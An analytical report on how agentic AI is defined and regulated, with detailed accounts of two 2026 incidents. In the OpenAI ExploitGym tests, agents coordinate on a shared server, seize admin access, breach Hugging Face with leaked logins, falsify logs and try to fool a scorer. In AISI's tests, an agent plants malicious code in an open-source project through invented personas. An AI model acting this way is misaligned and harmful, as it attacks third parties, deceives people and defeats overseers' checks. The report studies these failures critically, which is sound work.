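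The Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of systems that meet its definition of AI. The Act bans certain kinds of harmful manipulation whatever the software, and its stricter rules for high-risk uses will start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. A coding agent outside the high-risk areas may be subject to few duties, though the developer of its underlying model may have more. Regulators can consider a model's autonomy and use of software tools when they decide whether it poses "systemic risk". Developers of models in that category must assess and reduce the dangers.

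The Act's transparency rules, in force since 2 August 2026, treat chatbots and agents alike. Under Article 50, people should know when they are dealing with AI. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's 2026 guidelines on that article, lists AI agents beside chatbots, voice assistants and humanoid robots. The European Commission (2026) also mentioned "chatbots and AI agents" together when it announced the guidelines. Grouping them makes sense for a rule against deception, because people can mistake either for a human. The rule applies more obviously to A, which only talks to people, than to E, which mostly exchanges text with other software.

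### Providers and deployers

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Suppose one company develops a language model, a second builds it into a coding agent, and a shop uses that agent to work on its website. The first company is the provider of the model, the second is the provider of the AI system, and the shop is the deployer.

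Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's article on the Article 50 guidelines, explains that a deployer takes responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and for how it is used. A deployer does not have to understand or control the technology. A company that hires an advertising agency is probably a deployer if it tells the agency which AI system to use and how, but it is not one if it leaves the choice of methods to the agency.

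Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego, postgraduate researchers in law and engineering, think these roles don't work for agents. If a deployer takes a freely available model, adds an agent loop and connects it to a live database, they argue in *Mind the Gap* (2026), the Act has no clear way to allocate liability for the result. But *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from AAIF, an industry foundation, suggests that a business that builds an agent and offers it under its own brand may count as the agent's provider, whoever made the model.

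A deployer that buys a finished agent and only widens its permissions is a harder case. According to AAIF, a deployer can become a provider by substantially changing a high-risk system, or by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the shop lets its coding agent change customer records as well as web pages, that may be neither kind of change, so the provider and deployer would stay the same even though the agent can now cause much more harm.

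Osmond and Jego also object that the Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", although nobody can predict the steps an agent will take. Developers can still predict what kinds of steps an agent will take, at least when they give it only a few software tools. The travel assistant, D, cannot move money if its software has no payment function. E is much harder to predict because it can run any command on a computer, which lets it write new programs for itself.

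The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents got into outside organisations' systems (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Constantin had not independently verified the report. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover a company's tests. An agent can meet every part of Article 3(1) and still fall outside the Act for a reason like this.

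### Results for the five test systems

| System | OECD: "AI agent" | OECD: "agentic AI" | AI Act: "AI system" | EDPS: "agentic AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Chatbot, training alone | No: it only replies | No | Yes | No |
| (B) Chatbot that searches | Arguably: it adjusts its searches to the results | No | Yes | No |
| (C) Reminder script | No: it adapts to nothing | No | Probably: a model writes the message | No |
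| (D) Travel assistant | Yes | No, if it is a single agent | Yes | No, if it is a single agent |
| (E) Coding agent | Yes | No, if it is a single agent | Yes | No, if it is a single agent |

The AI Act's definition includes all five systems, while the OECD and EDPS definitions of agentic AI may include none. Each result fits the definition's purpose. The Act needs a broad definition because its later provisions determine which systems face strict rules, while the OECD and the EDPS were describing a kind of technology. But none of these definitions singles out D and E, the two systems in the table whose own choices have serious effects outside the conversation. The OECD's separate definition of an AI agent does, though it is unclear whether it also includes B.

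### Older texts from the United States and Singapore

The main risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in January 2023, has no separate definition of agentic AI. Like the EU and the OECD, NIST defines AI systems in general and allows for different levels of autonomy. It adds that arrangements between people and AI "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual".

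Testers can evaluate an agent even if its route through a task is unpredictable. Osmond and Jego argue that NIST's approach to testing cannot work for agents, because testers traditionally compare a fixed output with a known answer. But METR lets an agent choose its own route and then checks whether it has succeeded. Such tests can miss harm done along the way, so testers also need to examine the agent's actions.

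Singapore's general AI framework of 2020 describes "human-out-of-the-loop" systems, in which the AI has full control "without the option of human override". C comes closer to that description than E, because nobody reads C's message before it goes out, while an engineer watching E could stop it. Singapore issued a separate framework for agentic AI in 2026, but Osmond and Jego's survey covers only the 2020 text. Their criticism of Singapore therefore concerns a document written before language models could do agentic work.

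### Osmond and Jego's criticism

Osmond and Jego reviewed eleven definitions: nine from public bodies, one from an academic paper and one from a bank's press release. They believe the same mistakes recur because lawyers and officials write definitions without enough help from engineers. One of those mistakes, they say, is defining agentic AI by the number of agents. A single model with a loop and permission to change a database can do more harm than several models that only send one another messages.

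Osmond and Jego also accuse officials of confusing a model's ability with the system built around it. The G7 group of large economies, for example, directs its principles at "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". That wording leaves out an agent built on a less advanced model, which may still be able to delete files. Osmond and Jego are right that rules for agents should cover it. But the model's ability matters too. Early users of Auto-GPT found that its loop worked but the agent still failed to finish its tasks. A regulator therefore needs to know both what the model can do and what the surrounding software lets it do.

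Their objection to describing software in human terms is less convincing. They dislike official descriptions that say software "reasons" or makes "judgment calls", because these may lead regulators to examine a machine's supposed judgement instead of its permissions and code. Their example is an EDPS warning that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data", which they think can happen only if a developer fails to restrict access properly. But the agent that cut the household bills could have legitimate access to both a bank statement and an insurance form, and still use information from one to fill in the other. "Determine new uses" is a fair description of what the company has to prevent, whether or not the software deliberates as a person does.

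Osmond and Jego also write that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its permissions, its code and the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model. Permissions and code can block an action, but a system prompt is only text, which a prompt injection may override. They recognise this weakness elsewhere in the paper, where they call a proposal for agents that check their own plans against a treaty "merely advanced prompt engineering".

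The government of New South Wales describes an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning", but Osmond and Jego point out that in most agents on the market, the model stays fixed and only the notes and records it receives change. They conclude that the system "has not changed at all", so officials should not require a new assessment merely because it appears to learn. That goes too far, because the notes are part of the system and somebody should check them. If E saves a note that an engineer always approves deletions, it may delete more files the next day, even though its model is the same.

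The definition they propose repeats several of the faults they criticise. Their agentic system works by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" with "minimal human intervention", and it adapts its behaviour to human feedback. This wording relies on the same human terms and matters of degree they object to, and the definition does not mention the loop.

### Autonomy in levels

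Their most important argument is that autonomy is not a scale. They write that an ordinary language model becomes an agent when a developer puts it in an agent loop. Removing human supervision from a chatbot without a loop does not make it an agent, and a system with a loop is still an agent even if a person approves every command.

The OECD paper, as PPC Land describes it, instead grades a system by what a person has to do before it acts:

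| Level of action autonomy | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The system recommends and a person decides whether to act | A suggests a hotel |
| Low | The system acts only if a person approves | D pays for a flight |
| Medium | The system acts unless a person stops it | E runs a command while an engineer watches |
| High | The system acts without human involvement | C sends its reminder, or E works overnight |

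C and E share the top level, although C always does the same thing and E may take hundreds of different actions. Osmond and Jego are right on this point, because the scale measures supervision and cannot identify an agent. But the scale captures a difference between D and E that the loop does not. Both have loops, and it matters a great deal to D's user whether the assistant stops before it spends her money.

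Osmond and Jego argue that autonomy has no levels, but they also refer to "Level 3" agents. They describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between a model's text and the function it calls. This implies that autonomy can vary by degree, because people can require confirmation for some actions and not for others.

The number of approvals is a poor measure of human oversight. If D takes 50 actions and asks for approval only before the payment, a person approves 2% of them. If a person approved the other 49 and the payment went through without approval, the figure would be 98%, but the protection would be much worse. Australia's addendum handles this better by recommending approval in advance for sensitive actions, such as payments or mass notifications. It also offers two lighter forms of oversight: live supervision with the ability to intervene, and checks afterwards.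 An organisation can use all three for different actions by the same agent.

Other schemes grade something closer to the loop. Darous describes a Hugging Face scheme whose lowest agentic level begins when a model's output can direct a sequence of actions. Higher levels add software tools and multi-step reasoning, and the highest includes co-ordinating several agents. CIANum's five levels run from software that follows predefined rules to systems that complete a task without human involvement in any intermediate decision. CIANum can therefore place C near the bottom, even though nobody supervises it. Hugging Face's top level has the same drawback as the OECD's definition of agentic AI, since adding a second agent may raise a system's level without making it more dangerous.

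The loop is partly a matter of degree. Suppose a developer lets the model choose at most $N$ actions before the program stops. If $N = 1$, the model never sees the result of its action and cannot respond to it. If $N = 2$, it can correct one mistake or make it worse. Osmond and Jego are right to emphasise this difference, because it changes how the system works. But both the searching chatbot (B) and E have a loop, even though B may stop after three actions and E after three thousand. Applied strictly, Osmond and Jego's test would put B and E in the same category, and only permissions, approvals and the number of steps would distinguish them.

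Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals and their generality, meaning the range of tasks they can handle. This gives each agent a profile instead of a rank on a single scale. D might score low on generality and fairly high on autonomy until payment, while E would score high on most of the four. A profile is more informative, but a regulator who wants to impose a duty still has to choose a threshold.

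In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose ruling out the highest level of autonomy. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and are most severe when no human constraints remain. But a ban on "full" autonomy would be easy to avoid. E's developer could add a stop button and say that a person could have intervened, even if nobody was watching when the agent deleted the database. A rule that required approval before E deleted live data would apply whatever level of autonomy the developer claimed.

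## Agents that went beyond their instructions in summer 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Nobody had told the agents to take either action. Both incidents began as tests of how well models can attack computer systems, and the organisations that ran the tests have published detailed accounts.

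### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most its models could do.

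According to the test's designers, 30% to 40% of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days, which gave those with impossible tasks a long time to look for another way to pass.

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links it could not open, and tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later another agent, looking for a missing file, used the same server to leave a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop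 it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company fixed the weakness, switched to a fresh copy of the server and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The fix lasted about a day. By the evening of 8 July, agents had found new ways to leave messages on the server and reach the internet. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed account of what followed. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work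 alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They gave themselves names, asked one another for help and handed out assignments. One agent with a large budget sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents ran their own commands on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join them. About 700 took part. In under 13 hours they expanded their access from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public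 can use with the usual filters on.

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its servers.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. They did not submit flags obtained this way because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym. It led them to expect that a scorer would check their action logs and fail any agent that had used the wrong method to get its flag, but OpenAI had never turned on such a check.

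| | The right flag | The right route to it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | Required | Required |
| The scorer the agents expected | Checks it | Checks it, by reading the log |
| The scorer OpenAI used | Checks it | Does not check it |

The agents could therefore have got full marks by cheating in the simplest way. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, looking on its servers for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

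OpenAI's report gives a different motive, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) explained the July break-in the same way. For the agents on the message board, the investigators' account is better supported. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the models wrote before each action, and found that many of these agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, which would leave no solution to steal. OpenAI's description fits the longer period that its report covers, since it found that most cheating in training involved looking up published answers. The motive matters because a stolen answer spoils one result, whereas a general method for fooling the scorer would have spoiled them all.

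The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and they generally tended to help their "peers". Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% took part. At least one refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious.

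The House of Commons Library's *AI Safety* briefing tells MPs that the agents "took steps to conceal their activity". That is accurate, but readers could easily think the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering their logs, and about 7% falsified some entries, apparently in small trials. Whenever the agents gave a purpose in their reasoning, it was to trick the automated scorer. The same method might also fool an investigator, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out falsified entries that they missed.

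Their evidence has other limits. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though they say the report notes any important removals. The transcripts were so long that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading, and the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. A commenter on the forum version called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The number of messages comes from the server's files, so it is more reliable than the account of motive, which depends on what the models wrote about themselves and on another model's interpretation of it.

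### A person reading every reply

Safety changes in four ways when an AI system can act: its outputs can take effect before anyone reads them, some effects cannot be undone, the system may treat text it reads as instructions, and it can produce more than people can check. All four contributed to what happened at Hugging Face, though not equally.

The most important factor was that no one was reading what the agents did. They searched for login details, tried them and uploaded a malicious file as separate actions, and anyone at OpenAI who had seen the first as a proposal could have rejected it. But the agents did too much for that kind of supervision to be possible. At one minute per message, one person would have needed nearly seven months of full-time work just to read the message board, and the messages were only a small part of what the agents did.

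The agents also treated text from other agents on the same test as instructions. In a typical prompt injection, the text comes from an attacker. Wijk and colleagues think the agents that received assignments may have believed they were legitimate. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved channel, which may have encouraged this. Hugging Face could replace its passwords and rebuild its servers, but it could not take back private data that the agents had already copied.

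If a tester had given the same model one of the impossible tasks in a chat window, the model might well have suggested looking for Hugging Face logins. The tester would then have had to find the logins, use them and enter the results in the chat, and would presumably have given up at the first step. The model also could not have found 1,200 collaborators, because no shared server would have connected the conversations.

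Even if the model had been confined to a chat window, a criminal could have followed the same suggestions on purpose. A person reading the model's suggestions can prevent a break-in that nobody wanted, but only if they understand what it is proposing. The investigators often needed a good deal of context to make sense of the agents' messages, so a tired employee approving them one at a time might have let some through.

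### AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a comparison of two "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which an agent practises an attack. AISI tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. OpenAI (2026) adds in a post about the tests that the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. The prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits.

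AISI had given the agents open access to the internet so that they could download software, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyber-attacks. It had not told them what they could and could not do online. The agents did not escape from anything, and AISI says none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to attack the range through a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal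 in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

The agent also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code. One member of the public who suspected a trick opened the code in an isolated environment. Another agent left public notes offering to work with any agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another company's agent had left in public view.

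AISI found out on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on someone being vigilant.

Quantity hardly mattered here, since one agent did most of it in a few days. It did matter that no one at AISI read each message before it went out. The open-source project's maintainer was reading, however, and the code could do nothing until he or she accepted it. With the project, the agent was therefore in the position of a chatbot with a suspicious user, except that it tried to change the maintainer's mind with invented colleagues, which a chatbot confined to one conversation cannot do. Some of the effects were also permanent in a small way, because people had already received the messages when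 AISI and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, removed what the agents had left there.

In a chat with an AISI tester, Mythos 5 could have written the same malicious code and drafted the same messages, but the tester would have had to open an account in a false name and lie to a volunteer to use them. The tester, a civil servant, would probably have stopped before opening a second account.

### Means and ultimate goals

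Newspapers described the agents as having gone rogue, which suggests that they had developed aims of their own. The two reports support a narrower conclusion. In both incidents people set the task, and the agents chose how to do it. Karnofsky's formula for tools and agents helps to show the difference. The operators wanted

$$\arg\max_{A \in S} P(A),$$

the action that does best on some measure $P$, chosen from the set $S$ of actions they would accept. An agent that goes too far in choosing its own means keeps $P$ but searches a larger set, namely everything its environment lets it do. An agent that chose its own ultimate goal would replace $P$ with something else.

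AISI's case fits the first description closely. AISI writes that the agent acted to complete its assigned task, and that deception was a by-product. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

The Hugging Face case is less clear-cut, partly because the agents' goal was not quite the one in their instructions. They were pursuing a passing score, whereas OpenAI wanted them to find a working attack by a particular route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with its technical report, describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The company's own training seems to have caused this. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on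 a test website with a particular time on it, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded the agent for doing so. A model that goes through many such tasks learns to pursue the score, a goal that it did not choose and nobody intended.

Some agents also sacrificed their own chances of success to help the group. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might reveal something useful to everyone else. This is an odd way to pursue the goal in a prompt and may count as adopting a new one, although the group was only trying to pass the same test, most of the volunteers had little to lose, and OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate.

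When Hugging Face cut off access, several of the remaining agents reported to the board that a password no longer worked, or decided to wait until the service recovered. This looks more like a system stuck on a task than one trying to keep control of what it had taken. But the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

The remedy depends on whether an agent chose unacceptable means to a goal that people set or pursued a different goal. Narrower permissions, clearer rules and achievable tasks should all help in the first case, but they would be much less reliable in the second. The distinction makes no difference to victims such as the maintainer, who faced the same false identities whether the agent was trying to capture a flag in a simulated network or had a more sinister goal.

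### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a rate

Ten in 122 is about 8%, and it would be easy to conclude that one agent run in twelve goes wrong. The figure cannot support that even for AISI's own tests, because it mixes models that behaved very differently. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
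| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 less often, the overall figure would have been lower with no change in any model's behaviour.

The runs also influenced one another. Agents found accounts and notes that earlier agents had left online, and GPT-5.6 Sol's run used a key from another company's agent. Ten runs that share materials are weaker evidence of how often agents go beyond their instructions than ten independent runs. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent.

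The conditions were also unusual. The chance of an unsanctioned action in ordinary use is an average over all the conditions $c$ in which people run agents, each weighted by how common it is:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned}) = \sum_c P(\text{unsanctioned} \mid c)\,P(c).$$

AISI measured one term of this sum, for an agent with orders to attack, its filters off, open internet access and a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. Hardly anyone runs a travel assistant this way, so $P(c)$ for this condition is close to zero in ordinary use. The tests did not measure the other terms.

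The rate in ordinary use may be tiny, but the number of incidents also depends on the number of runs. If one run in a million went wrong, a product with ten million runs a day would have ten incidents daily. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the rate, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside tests.

### What can be learned from tests

Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. This seems unlikely, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved, and AISI has no product to sell. The more serious objection is that the incidents, though real, are weak evidence of how agents behave in normal use.

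Both organisations had deliberately removed safeguards. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and AISI's prompts were sometimes wrong. OpenAI disclosed a third incident, in which the model was hardly at fault, in the same post as its account of AISI's tests. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had told a model that it had no internet access and should attack a fictional target. The environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the target's name matched that of a real website, which the model attacked. In the AISI case, AISI wrote in its technical report, in a passage that Willison quotes, that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

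OpenAI has also tested what its ordinary safeguards would have done. With the instructions and surrounding software that it supplies to customers, the tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run that OpenAI checked. Narayan told MPs that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

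OpenAI's figures are preliminary, and outsiders have not confirmed them. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when agents can share what they find, because a single agent posted the login details that hundreds of others then used. Still, the investigators think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

Narayan's claim is probably true of controls that work and that people act on. But OpenAI had monitoring, and the staff who received its alert on 27 June decided not to stop the run. AISI's general monitoring caught its agents only after they had been contacting strangers for up to three days. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice Narayan cites, published a warning about agents on 20 August, after both incidents. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) summarises it as calling for sandboxing, limited access,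 active human oversight and a way to shut agents down. Most of these measures were standard security practice long before August, but two of the best-equipped organisations in the field had not fully applied them. An ordinary company that runs a coding agent unsupervised on a live system is unlikely to do better.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own account of events in May weakens this claim. The agent that first tried to get out through the internal server was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that left the first note was looking for a data file. Neither had been told to attack anything. Broken links and missing files are common in office work, and AISI saw unsanctioned actions even in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to succeed legitimately. Two weeks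 after the Hugging Face incident, another company's model behaved similarly in a different organisation's test. OpenAI accepts part of this point. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, it concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models' aims had departed from their developers' intentions. Better controls can contain such a model, but they don't change what it will try to do.

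The tests are therefore good evidence that current models will sometimes deceive people and break into systems to finish a task, but they are a poor guide to how often customers' agents do so. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, which is mildly reassuring, but such activity could go unnoticed. OpenAI took a week to discover what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, even with full logs of their actions, and many businesses keep no such logs.

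Narayan also told MPs that in each incident the organisations affected "had met cyber security standards in their jurisdictions". This need not conflict with his statement that existing controls would have prevented the incidents, because the two statements probably refer to different organisations. The controls he had in mind were mostly for organisations that run agents, such as OpenAI or AISI. The organisations affected were presumably those the agents reached, such as Hugging Face, which could meet every standard that applied to it without having any say in how OpenAI supervised its tests.

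## Harm that a chatbot can do by conversation alone

In both incidents of July 2026, a person who read each output before it took effect would probably have prevented most of the harm. The proposal to build tools instead of agents relies on the same idea, that a system which only talks is safe because somebody else decides what happens next. For a chatbot, the chance that a conversation leads to harm is roughly

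$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{bad answer}) \times P(\text{person acts on it} \mid \text{bad answer}).$$

An agent that needs no approval acts on its bad answers without giving anyone a chance to reject them. A chatbot is safer only to the extent that people reject its bad answers. They may not do so often if they cannot tell a bad answer from a good one, or if the chatbot is persuasive.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

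The best evidence on how convincing chatbots can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or AISI, which supported the research. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 paid online participants held typed conversations with either a language model or a human persuader, without being told which.

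In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and their instructions were to persuade by providing information. The table gives the human persuaders' effect compared with the control group, and the models' lead over them, in points on the 100-point scale:

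| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models moved people by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among participants who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

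Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their old conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

### Too many claims to check

The models seem to have won by writing more. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while a model's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across the experiments this number closely predicted persuasion. The researchers changed speed and length together,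 though, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Agents can do more than anyone has time to read, but a reader can also fail as a safeguard when there is time. These participants had the whole conversation in front of them and still could not pick out the errors.

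### Real money

People give up nothing when they change an opinion on a survey, so the fourth experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The experiment compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

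Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. The difference of 14.7p has a 95% confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p, so Claude was almost certainly more effective. The headline that AI was "more than 3x" as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5p to 11.6p. Claude got more people to donate, but most of its lead came from larger gifts.

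The model had no way to move money itself, but its words changed what people did with theirs. Although giving to Save the Children is not a harm, a fraudster would want the same influence over what people do with their money.

### How far the result goes

The effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to indistinguishable from zero. A new offer of £1 after four and a half months showed no lasting effect on donations. This is reassuring about people's settled opinions, but less so about decisions made once and soon after the conversation, such as transferring savings or voting the next day.

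The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for a long chat with a stranger. Few voters would spend 14 minutes typing to a campaign. Friends, doctors, experienced salespeople, or the same debaters speaking face to face might be more persuasive than the humans in these experiments were. The interface stopped persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which would have saved them time. The models, unlike most chatbots, were instructed to persuade. The experiments are strong evidence of how persuasive a model can be when someone sets it up to persuade, but they do not measure how much everyday chatbots change people's minds.

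### A wrong answer about a fare

A chatbot can also do harm by giving wrong information, without trying to persuade anyone. An example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,600 Canadian dollars and applied in time. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

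Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information on the site, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat.

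The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had included a link to another page with the correct rule. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another, and should not have to check one against the other. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to have reasonably relied on a careless and misleading statement. Moffatt's decision to buy was therefore part of the case against the airline. In this kind of claim, the damage happens through the user's final choice, so a chatbot's defenders can't treat that choice as a safeguard.

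The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and the sum was small. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI, and the conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to A, the chatbot answering from training alone, if a company used it to answer customers' questions on its website.

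### China's rules on emotional conversation

Some governments regulate conversation directly. At the end of 2025, China published draft rules on chatbots that imitate people. The draft was aimed at addiction and other psychological harm, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final version came into force on 15 July 2026. It covers services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication to provide "ongoing emotional interaction", according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

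Companies that offer such services must not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. They also must not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The ban on excessive catering targets something close to chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

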